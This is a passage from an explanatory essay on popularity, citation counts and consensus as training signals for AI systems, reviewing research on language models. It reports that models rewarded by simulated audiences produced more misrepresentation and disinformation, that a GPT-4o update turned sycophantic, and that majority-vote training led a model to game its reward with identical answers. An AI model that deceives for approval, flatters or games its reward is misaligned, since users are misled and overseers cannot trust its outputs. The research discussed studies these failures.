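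The average quality of the chosen items is 0.67 if every choice follows quality and 0.5, no better than choosing at random, if every choice follows popularity. A mixture did better than either, and the average was highest when about 40% of choices followed popularity and attention fell gradually down the ranking, with the tenth item chosen a tenth as often as the first. When attention fell more steeply, with the tenth item chosen a hundredth as often, the ranking settled too early and continued to reflect early luck.

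*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion. In its model, each user looks at a few items, selected partly by the ranking, and picks the best. If the ranking ignores popularity, comparing two items is enough for popularity to match quality in the end, though users pick many poor items on average. A gradual fall in attention down the ranking is harmful, because users may have to compare a very large number of items to guarantee the right order. With a steep fall, comparing a few is enough again. The leading item is then nearly always among those a user compares, so users seldom pick a worse item, but they pick a better one whenever they see it. However, the top item takes most of the market.

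The models differ in how easily users can find a neglected item. In Nematzadeh's best mixture, 60% of choices range over the whole catalogue regardless of rank, so a good item can't stay hidden. Gaeta's users see only a selection that depends on the ranking, and the test is stricter because the whole order must end up correct from any starting point. In both models, popularity is informative only if enough people judge the items for themselves. Neither model used data on real choices, so this shared condition matters more than the exact thresholds. In Gaeta's model, the order gets worse as more users take the best-seller, until no amount of care by the remaining users can correct it. A shopping agent that always bought the best-seller would have the same effect.

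### Creators who work for the ranking

So far the items have stayed the same while their counts changed, but on a real platform creators also change the items. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each channel. Creators who want a better ranking may adjust the length, type or description of their videos to suit the predictor.

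They define a platform's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in participants' data through its choice of model. If this is small, the platform can gain little from steering participants and may as well train on past data. If it is large, the platform can profit by making people easier to predict, for instance by rewarding creators whose videos are all alike.

A platform's power over its participants depends on their alternatives. Suppose recommendations on one platform are worth $100 a month to a creator, its model recommends long videos more often, and each minute of padding costs the creator $8. With nowhere else to publish, the creator would add up to 12.5 minutes. If another platform offered $60 a month for unpadded videos, the limit would be 5 minutes, because more padding would cost over $40, the difference between the two platforms. Hardt and colleagues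 prove a similar result for competing platforms in a simplified market, where two platforms that are perfect substitutes may have no power at all. Real creators often can't move their audience so easily.

Long videos may once have held viewers because thorough creators made them. When everyone pads their videos, length no longer indicates thoroughness, and a retrained model should give it less weight. Creators will then look for whatever the new model scores highly.

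Audience feedback doesn't necessarily teach creators to do better work either. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied about 140 million votes on 42 million comments at four news sites. Commenters who received down-votes went on to write more, and their later comments were worse. Up-votes did not improve commenters' later comments. The study was not randomized, so unmeasured differences between commenters could explain part of the result.

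### Language models trained to win an audience

A language model can adapt to an audience much faster than a human author. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles to work from, and instructed them to stay truthful.

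For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. The researchers trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to reproduce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the audience members' comments. The audience usually chose messages from models trained with text feedback more often.

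The results below are for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for problems.

| Task and model | Win rate | Messages with problems, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
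| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging harm: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging harm: 1.0% → 1.4% |

The false claims were often small, specific details. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In an election message, a trained model also accused the "radical progressive left" of an assault on the Constitution, whereas the original model had only called the candidate a defender of the Constitution.

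Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the increases were small. El and Zou emphasize relative changes, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts. With one post for each of the 1,024 test articles, that is a rise from about 17 false posts to 49, which is too large to attribute to chance. For Qwen's sales pitches, a 40% rise means about 13 misleading pitches instead of 9, which could easily be chance. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood.

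### What a simulated audience leaves out

In El and Zou's experiment, a "sale" meant that a simulated customer chose one of two pitches. The customers saw only the pitches and never received a product, so they couldn't discover that the watch case wasn't silicone, return the watch or distrust the seller next time. Real customers can do all of these things, at least for faults they notice. The experiment is therefore a better model of a single click on an advert than of a business that depends on repeat customers.

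Training against GPT-4o-mini could also have taught the models what appeals to GPT-4o-mini in particular. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated rate. This is good evidence that the pitches' appeal carries over to people, but they did not check this for elections or social media.

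El and Zou's experiment shows that rewarding approval can increase deception when the audience can't check the facts. They describe the danger as a race to the bottom among competitors, but each model learned from a choice between two of its own messages, and no rival adapted in response. Whether competition between learners would increase deception further, or would reward a seller for exposing another's false claims, remains untested.

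### Clicks, thumbs-ups and stars in real systems

Companies already train language models on real audience responses. Facebook lets advertisers use a language model to generate variations of their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on the past click rates of ads, then trained the language model to score well on it. In a ten-week randomized test with about 35,000 advertisers, the new model's ads had a 6.7% higher click rate than those of a model trained to imitate good examples. The clicks came from real people, unlike in El and Zou's experiment. But people click before they have seen the product, so the higher click rate doesn't show whether the ads became more informative or more misleading.

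In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the added reward had weakened another training signal that had been limiting flattery. The update included other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

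Popularity can also determine what data a model learns from. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can star a project, often to bookmark it or show approval. Developers of code-writing models have used stars as an easy way to select good training data. In the best-known test of this idea, *SantaCoder* (2023), Ben Allal and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript code. The model trained only on files from projects with at least five stars did worse on programming tests than one trained without that filter. Stars measure whether people noticed and liked a project, which may have little to do with how useful each of its files is for teaching a model to program.

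GitHub stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, by He and colleagues, reports a surge in fake stars in 2024. Many promoted short-lived projects that contained malware. For projects that used fake stars to attract real users, the benefit lasted less than two months, so the false popularity was less self-fulfilling than in the music market. Fake stars could still get a project past a five-star training filter, because the project needs those stars only on the day a developer collects the data.

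## What does a model learn from citation counts?

A citation takes more effort to give than a click or a star, because it requires writing a paper. It also usually comes from someone who works on the subject. This makes citation counts attractive for training AI systems to judge or propose research. But researchers, like the listeners in the music experiment, can see what others have already chosen, and many find papers through search engines that put heavily cited ones near the top.

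### How a small lead grows

In 1968 Robert K. Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for much the same work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the idea a mathematical form, *cumulative advantage*. It follows the same rule as the Pólya urn described earlier, so a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to its current count plus one.

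Suppose two equally good papers, A and B, come out in the same week, and a well-attended talk brings A three early citations. A's chance of getting the next citation is then 4/5, which is also its expected share of all later citations. Nine citations after those first three, the expected totals are about 10 for A and 2 for B. A hundred citations after the first three, they are 83 and 20.

A better paper can catch up with one that has an early lead, but it takes time. Even if readers would cite B twice as readily as A when their counts are equal, A's early lead gives it a two-thirds chance of getting the next citation. On average, B catches up when each paper has about 15 citations, so anyone who compares the counts before then will probably rank the papers wrongly.

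Two papers are rarely equally good, but some authors have published the same paper in two journals. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2009) uses these duplicates as a natural experiment. The copy in the more prestigious journal received about twice as many citations on average, a difference the paper's content can't explain.

Luck such as A's talk would mostly average out over many papers, like the random first votes on comments. But a model would learn any early advantage that shows in the text, such as a fashionable topic or a confident tone.

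### A judge trained on 720,341 pairs

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. The team, led by Fudan University, used citations to train one set of language models to judge papers and another to propose ideas.

They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to 2024, and paired those from the same subfield with similar dates. They kept a pair if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Papers A and B above would typically qualify after those nine further citations, with A labelled as the better paper. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

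The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing and picks one. It gets a reward of 1 if that paper has more citations and 0 otherwise. In the tests, it saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The results below are for the judge built on Qwen3-30B.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
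|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (news, social media and similar) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Without this training, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test. The trained judge's lead of 11 pairs in 1,000 is too small to show it is better, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science. But training clearly brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a leading commercial one.

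Tong and colleagues also checked some simpler explanations. In one test, both papers in each pair came from the same computer scientist and the same quarter of the year. In another, the two papers had very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge had learned more than which authors, institutions or broad topics attract citations.

### Quality, or what the community rewards?

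Tong and colleagues argue that a community's verdict is a reasonable standard of taste. They cite the philosopher David Hume, who thought the joint verdict of qualified judges could provide one. On this view, citations record what thousands of researchers decided was worth building on. The judge model's success with new papers, other fields and other measures then suggests that it has learned something general about scientific value.

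Memorized citation counts can't explain the results, because training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers published after Qwen3-30B's release. Conference reviewers also score papers before most citations arrive, so the judge must have learned something that appeals to readers before a citation lead has had time to grow.

It is harder to say whether the judge has learned to recognize quality. The people who review for ICLR, share papers online and cite them belong to overlapping communities, and they may have common preferences that have little to do with whether a paper is right or useful. If machine-learning researchers overrate papers that announce a new benchmark record, reviewers, online readers and citing authors will probably all do so. A judge would pass all these tests whether it had learned this preference or had learned to recognize good science.

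The tests also don't measure the "long-term" part of the definition. The citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when even the oldest had been out for less than 19 months. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers get little attention at first and become influential much later. If a judge could identify those papers from their abstracts, that would be much better evidence of taste, because its predictions would have to differ from the community's first reaction.

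### Ideas that nobody has tried

The idea generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. During training, it wrote eight follow-ups for each paper, and a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge compared every pair. Each follow-up's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, so one that beat five of the other seven earned 0.71.

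Tong and colleagues tested the generator by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on pairs of ideas. The 30-billion-parameter generator beat its untrained version for 81.5% of starting papers from the training period and 83.0% of later ones. A 4-billion-parameter generator did so for 76.5% and 76.0%. Training raised the larger generator's average win rate against ideas written by the three voting models from 30.3% to 54.2%. The trained generator beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but won only 43% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro.

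Most of this improvement did not depend on citations. The larger generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time, or 70.5% for later papers, when the judge was a Qwen model with no citation training. Training the judge on citations raised those figures by 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

The test also used almost the same question as the training. The voting models had to choose which idea would have "a higher citation count", and the generator had been trained to win that comparison. Tong and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that the three models' majority vote was 84.4% accurate on real papers. But the researchers who wrote those papers hadn't spent thousands of attempts learning what a language model predicts will be cited. They had also done the research, while an abstract for an imaginary paper can include any result. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody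 has tested the ideas by experiment and that the evaluation may not fully reflect the ideas' potential impact.

There is some direct evidence that language models are poor stand-ins for researchers here. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model on each of five raters' opinions of 2,000 research ideas. Models trained on one language model's ratings agreed with another language model on 76–91% of pairs, but with two PhD researchers on only 46–67%. Models trained on either researcher's ratings agreed with the other researcher about 75% of the time. Two people are a small sample, and they rated how much they liked each idea rather than how often others would cite it. Still, it would be unwise to assume that scientists would pick the same winners as language models.

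Citations are also used to train and test other systems. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained an idea generator on citation data from over 100,000 computer science papers. To make the evaluation less circular, it compared the generator's ideas with published ones that had the same goal, but the result is still an estimate of impact. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), gives citations 29.5% of the weight in its correct answers and journal prestige another 15.3%. It weights the other five measures, which include novelty, by how well they predict those two. A model could therefore score well by predicting what gets cited.

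### Labels that come from experiments

Some researchers train models on whether an idea worked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a shared test. The model reads the research goal and a description of each method with the results removed, then predicts which method scored higher. A trained 8-billion-parameter model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

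Popularity can't raise a method's score on a fixed test, so this label depends much less on opinion than a citation count does. Opinion still affects which tests researchers care about and which methods they try. The label is also narrower. A method can top a leaderboard that no longer matters, and many important papers, such as those that pose a new question, don't appear on one.

Another such label is whether a finding replicates when other scientists repeat the study. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained simple trading agents on the outcomes of 402 replications in the social and behavioural sciences. The agents then traded alongside people in prediction markets on 30 new replications. The mixed markets did at least as well as markets of agents alone in four of six fields, but did worse in marketing and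 education. These comparisons are very rough because each field had only five studies. The agents' inputs include facts about a paper's authors and journal, so reputation can still affect their forecasts. But training should make them rely on reputation only as far as it predicts replication.

### Do language models favour papers that are already famous?

A language model can affect citations without being trained on them, because scientists use language models to find references and write about them. When models have to name references themselves, they strongly favour well-known work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found that the real papers they cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the same fields. But people also cite famous papers more than typical ones, so this comparison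 exaggerates the difference between models and people.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Citing Less Critically*. They took 1,746 recent papers on language processing, hid each sentence that contained a citation, and asked six models to write a replacement with the same number of references. The papers the models cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors cited. Part of this gap may arise because models are more likely to remember the details of a famous paper correctly. The researchers could match only 40–82% of the models' references to real papers, compared with 87% of the human authors'. The models were also less critical, with 11–17% of their citations disputing the cited work or contrasting with it, compared with 19% of the human authors'.

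In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) minimised the influence of memory and fame by giving eleven models real titles and abstracts with invented authors and no citation counts. The models could cite up to 10 of 30 papers at a time. Over many choices from a pool of 120 papers, the 12 papers cited most often got 23–30% of the citations, compared with 16% expected from random choice. Models from different companies favoured much the same papers, and GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed when the researchers had the abstracts reworded. Eight human experts showed no detectable shared preference, although one of them made most of the choices.

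The models in this experiment tended to prefer papers about core methods to papers about applications. They may have learned that preference from what scientists cite, or it may reflect a common idea of what a citable paper looks like. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

So far, these habits haven't shown up in scientists' own reference lists. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints and looked for signs of AI writing in their abstracts. After authors started using language models, they cited work that was about four months newer and had 2% fewer citations, relative to authors who didn't use them. This differs from the laboratory results probably because authors choose and check their references, often with tools that search for papers instead of recalling them. But the data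 end in June 2024, before research agents could write a literature review on their own, and the study can't show that the models caused the change.

### Has AI narrowed what scientists study?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Papers that used AI received about twice as many citations a year as other papers. As a group, though, they covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, measured by how far apart a sample of papers lies on a map that places similar papers close together. Their citations were also less equally distributed, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers.

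The study points to the availability of data, rather than scientists using AI to chase citations, as the cause of this pattern. The amount of data available on a topic mattered a great deal to how much AI its researchers used, whereas the topic's existing popularity and citations had almost no relation to it. Most of the period also predates modern language models, and the AI in these papers was mainly a tool for analysing data.

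Whole fields show little sign of narrowing since language models arrived. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the technical terms in randomly chosen papers overlapped, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily, but the decline began years before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. An apparent sharp narrowing in biology and medicine after 2022 disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, on topics such as licensing and authors' contributions, that had made papers look more alike.

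The two results are compatible. AI papers made up only 0.75% of those Hao and colleagues studied, so they could be noticeably more clustered than other papers without changing the average for a field.

Studies of individual scientists give mixed evidence on whether AI narrows research. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) links heavier use of AI writing to work across a wider range of fields, though it suggests that the heaviest users may already have been more exploratory. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) finds that American grant proposals with more signs of AI writing were more similar to recently funded work. Proposals come before papers, so if AI is narrowing research, the effect could appear in proposals first.

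### Which parts of the loop exist?

A model trained on citations could eventually change the citations that train its successor. That would take several steps, and researchers have observed only the early ones.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Attention brings a paper citations beyond its merit | Observed, in duplicate papers |
| A model learns to predict citations | Observed by Tong and colleagues |
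| Rewarding predicted citations changes the ideas a model proposes | Observed, but mainly through other models' votes |
| Scientists choose projects because such a model recommends them | Inferred |
| Those projects earn more citations than the scientists' own choices would have | Inferred |
| Developers train the next model on the resulting citations | Inferred, though likely if they update their data |

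A shorter feedback loop could form without an idea generator. If research assistants recommend well-cited papers and scientists cite what they recommend, the next assistant will learn from the resulting citations. Here too, researchers have observed models' preference for well-cited papers but not its effect on the scientific record. Alemohammad and colleagues ran their experiment for 12 rounds, adding papers written by the models each time, and the models' preferences neither weakened nor strengthened. But being cited never made a paper more likely to appear in later rounds, so the experiment lacked the feedback needed to complete the loop.

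Even the direction of the feedback is uncertain. If a popular model sends a thousand laboratories towards the same topic, their papers will all cite the topic's earlier work, which makes the model's past choices look better. The new papers will also compete for citations, and most may do worse than the model predicted. Tong and colleagues' judge compares two ideas at a time, and its input doesn't include how many other scientists have received the same suggestion.

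## What happens when models are rewarded for agreeing with other models?

Citations at least come from people who work on the subject, whereas a consensus reward comes entirely from models. A developer using this kind of reward trains a model to give the answer that most models give, or the one it gives in most of its own attempts.

Developers use consensus rewards because many tasks have no answer key. Software can check a sum or run a program, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks for AI agents may have several good outcomes. Human checking also gets more expensive as models' reasoning gets longer, and on the hardest problems even experts may need a model's help to find mistakes. Agreement takes little extra work to measure because reinforcement learning usually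 samples many answers to each question already. It is also often a sign that an answer is correct, since a question usually has many possible wrong answers and only one right one.

### Learning from a majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematics model with seven billion parameters on its own majority votes. Each round of training had four steps:

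1. **Sample.** The model answers each of 16 problems 32 times.
2. **Vote.** Software finds the most common final answer to each problem.
3. **Reward.** Every attempt that ends in that answer earns 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
4. **Update.** Training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

The correct answer plays no part in any of these steps. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to a single problem. If the majority answer has a share p of the samples, one round can raise its share to at most

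pc/(pc + 1 − p),

where c is a number above 1 that depends on how strongly the training penalizes large changes to the model. In other words, a round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by up to c.

Suppose 55% of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, the other 45% give the right one, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. The wrong answer's share rises to 65%, 73% and 80% over the first three rounds, and to 99% after ten. He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same, the model ends up giving it every time. If each vote used only 32 samples, the right answer would win the first vote about 29% of the time, and training could then favor it instead. But if the other 45% were spread over several answers, the common wrong answer would win almost every vote.

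This example exaggerates the harm because it treats one problem in isolation. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so its answer to each one depends mostly on what it learns from the others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one model's first training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet the update from the whole batch pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

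Wrong labels do little damage if their effects on the update point in different directions. Flipping a share ε of the rewards at random makes the average update 1 − 2ε times the update from the answer key. Flipping 30% therefore makes the average update 40% as large but leaves its direction unchanged. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped 30% by a single rule, penalizing the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in the same direction as the one from the answer key.

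### From early gains to collapse

Majority-vote training worked very well at first for Shafayat and colleagues. At its peak, it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems that were not in the training data. With two of the three training sets, the peak accuracy matched the best results from training with the answer key.

The third set contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy on it peaked after 400 to 600 rounds, at about three-quarters of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward jumped, because the model began writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Identical answers always match the majority, so they earn the highest possible reward.

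*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and it received full reward for both answers.

He et al. found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains how more data could cause collapse. In Ding's model, some parameters affect only one problem, while a shared parameter affects the answers to all of them, for example by making 0 a more likely answer. At first, different problems have different majority answers, so their effects on the shared parameter cancel out. But if chance pushes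 the parameter slightly towards one answer, that answer wins more votes, which push the parameter further.

This feedback works only while the model still gives mixed answers to a problem. In the simplest version, with two possible answers and three samples per problem, each answer's share must be between 21% and 79%. With few problems, the model settles on an answer to each one before the shared drift has grown. Each of N problems gets only 1/N of the training, so when there are more problems, their answers take longer to settle and the drift can dominate. In a small neural network, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared direction and brought it back by restoring that direction.

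Wilson and colleagues found that the errors in majority votes were no more aligned than random rewards, which seems to contradict Ding's account of drift. But they measured alignment at the start of training and after 10 and 20 updates, and the drift Ding describes begins as an imperceptible bias that takes time to grow. Training with the answer key also ended ahead in their experiments.

Shafayat and colleagues found that several precautions helped. They needed known answers to only 1% of the problems, or about 170, to tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there. Taking the majority votes from a fixed copy of the original model kept training stable, because the model could no longer change its own labels, and accuracy was about the same. Training only on the easiest third of the problems held off collapse for three passes through the data.

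Later attempts to make continued training safe have had less success. He et al. combined the most stable settings they could find, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Ding added a bonus for variety across each batch, which stopped the model from favouring one answer, but the instability reappeared in another shared pattern and accuracy still suffered. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su et al., 2026) instead uses the whole spread of a model's answers, penalizing overconfident attempts and those with little agreement.

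### Agreement between different models

A model's own samples tend to repeat its mistakes, so a vote among different models may be more reliable than a vote among those samples. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) compared the two. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Liu kept up to two solutions per problem that reached a target answer and trained the model to reproduce them. The target was the model's own majority answer, the majority answer of three models from other developers, or the answer key. Liu then repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K and on harder problems from MATH-500.

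| Target answer | 1.5B: MATH-500 | 1.5B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH-500 | 7B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Majority of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Answer key | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

For the smaller model, rewarding agreement with other models produced most of the improvement on MATH-500 that rewarding agreement with the answer key did. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the test probably used fewer than 500 problems. With 500 problems, scores change in steps of 0.2 points, so they can't change by exactly 4.5 or 1.5 points. With 200 problems they could, and the difference between those two results would be only six problems.

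Liu attributes the benefit to the other models making different mistakes. But those models were also larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model being trained, and two specialized in mathematics, so they may simply have been right more often. Either explanation fits the 7-billion-parameter result, where the advantage on MATH-500 disappeared. A fairer test would use models no more accurate than the one being trained.

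Different models' mistakes differ somewhat, but less than one might hope. Liu measured how strongly errors were correlated on five sets of questions. A score of 0 means one model's failure doesn't help predict another's, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. The average was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for large recent models from four developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

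Even a correlation of 0.47 greatly weakens a vote. In Liu's model, if each of M models is wrong with probability w and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that all are wrong at once is the product of

(wk + j)/(k + j)

for every j from 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1. Four models that are each wrong 30% of the time would all be wrong 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.47 this rises to 11%, and at 0.68 to 18%.

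When several models get the same question wrong, the errors do less harm if their answers differ, because no wrong answer then gets many votes. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and 14.3% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question. When all four agreed on MMLU-Pro, they were right only 70% of the time.

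Liu examined the six GPQA questions behind the 3% and found that two of the answers marked wrong were correct but in a format the grader didn't recognize. The other four were mistakes with a common cause. In one, all the models gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram. A consensus reward would teach a model to keep making such mistakes.

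### Paying only for informative agreement

An ordinary consensus reward pays as much for agreeing on the obvious as for agreeing on something hard to guess. *Peer prediction*, which economists developed to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them, pays for how much one answer helps to predict another. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a separate model estimates the probability of another participant's answer before and after seeing mine. I earn

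log Pr(other's answer given mine) − log Pr(other's answer).

If my answer raises the predicting model's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, my reward is 0.47, using natural logarithms. If my answer raises it from 0.95 to 0.96, my reward is only 0.01, although we agree almost every time. If my answer lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, my reward is -0.51. The predicting model's own reward comes from a proper scoring rule, so it does best by reporting its true estimates.

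Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Honesty also earns an average reward at least as high as any other equilibrium. The theorem requires all participants and predictors to have the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, which is unrealistic for models trained on different data.

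A second theorem therefore covers participants whose beliefs differ but come from a common distribution. It shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and predictors. With four possible answers and moderate disagreement (both of the theorem's measures of variation set to 1), the theorem requires about 1,470 of each to guarantee with 95% probability that a lie gains at most 0.1. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than the smallest one.

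There are also equilibria in which the models don't tell the truth. If every model always answers "yes", each answer is fully expected and every model gets zero reward. A model that starts telling the truth also gets zero, because its answer can't help predict answers that never change. They would all get higher rewards if they were all honest, but training adjusts each model from its current behavior and may never make them honest. Models that all swap "true" and "false" get exactly the same reward as honest ones once the predictor has learned the swap.

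Two markers can earn a higher reward by using the same irrelevant cue than by marking honestly. Suppose each passes half of the essays, and their honest verdicts match 70% of the time. Honest marking earns 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.08 on average. If they instead both pass the half with neat handwriting, and the predictor has no access to the handwriting, their verdicts always match and they earn ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each participant has only its own honest answer to report or distort. If the predictor is given both the handwriting and the rule, the markers earn nothing from following the rule.

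### Two attempts to train models this way

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on a model with eight billion parameters that had first been trained to deceive. They collected 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low one, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost, even though the predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters. Models with 0.135 billion and seven billion parameters worked less well when used as judges of the answers.

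This is good evidence that a weak model can help correct a stronger one when some of the answers it compares are honest. It doesn't test whether honesty remains an equilibrium, because the pairs were fixed before training. The model therefore could not learn, as the models trained on majority votes did, that a shared cue or a constant answer would also score well.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, used a similar score to set how much each model learns from a problem, rather than as a reward. Three small models from different families answer the problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. An earlier answer scores highly if it makes the reference easier to predict. A higher score means a smaller update. With the paper's settings, a score of 3 gives an update a weight of 0.27,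 compared with 0.5 for a score of zero.

Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training and majority-vote labels don't explain the gains. They say the larger updates correct models that disagree with the group, but the update they define trains each model to repeat its own answer, even a poor one. The models take turns being last in the sequence, where they learn from the reference answer, and this may contribute more to the improvement. The theorems about honesty don't apply, because no model receives its score as a reward.

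### A prejudice that everyone shares

Neither kind of reward can show whether the models agree because they are right. Della Penna and Reid proved this for people who label data. In their setting, some workers have real evidence about the correct label, but all workers know a common prejudice unrelated to it, such as teaching assistants' preference for neat handwriting. Each worker wants to be identified as well informed, and a computer program is used to identify the informed workers from their labels alone.

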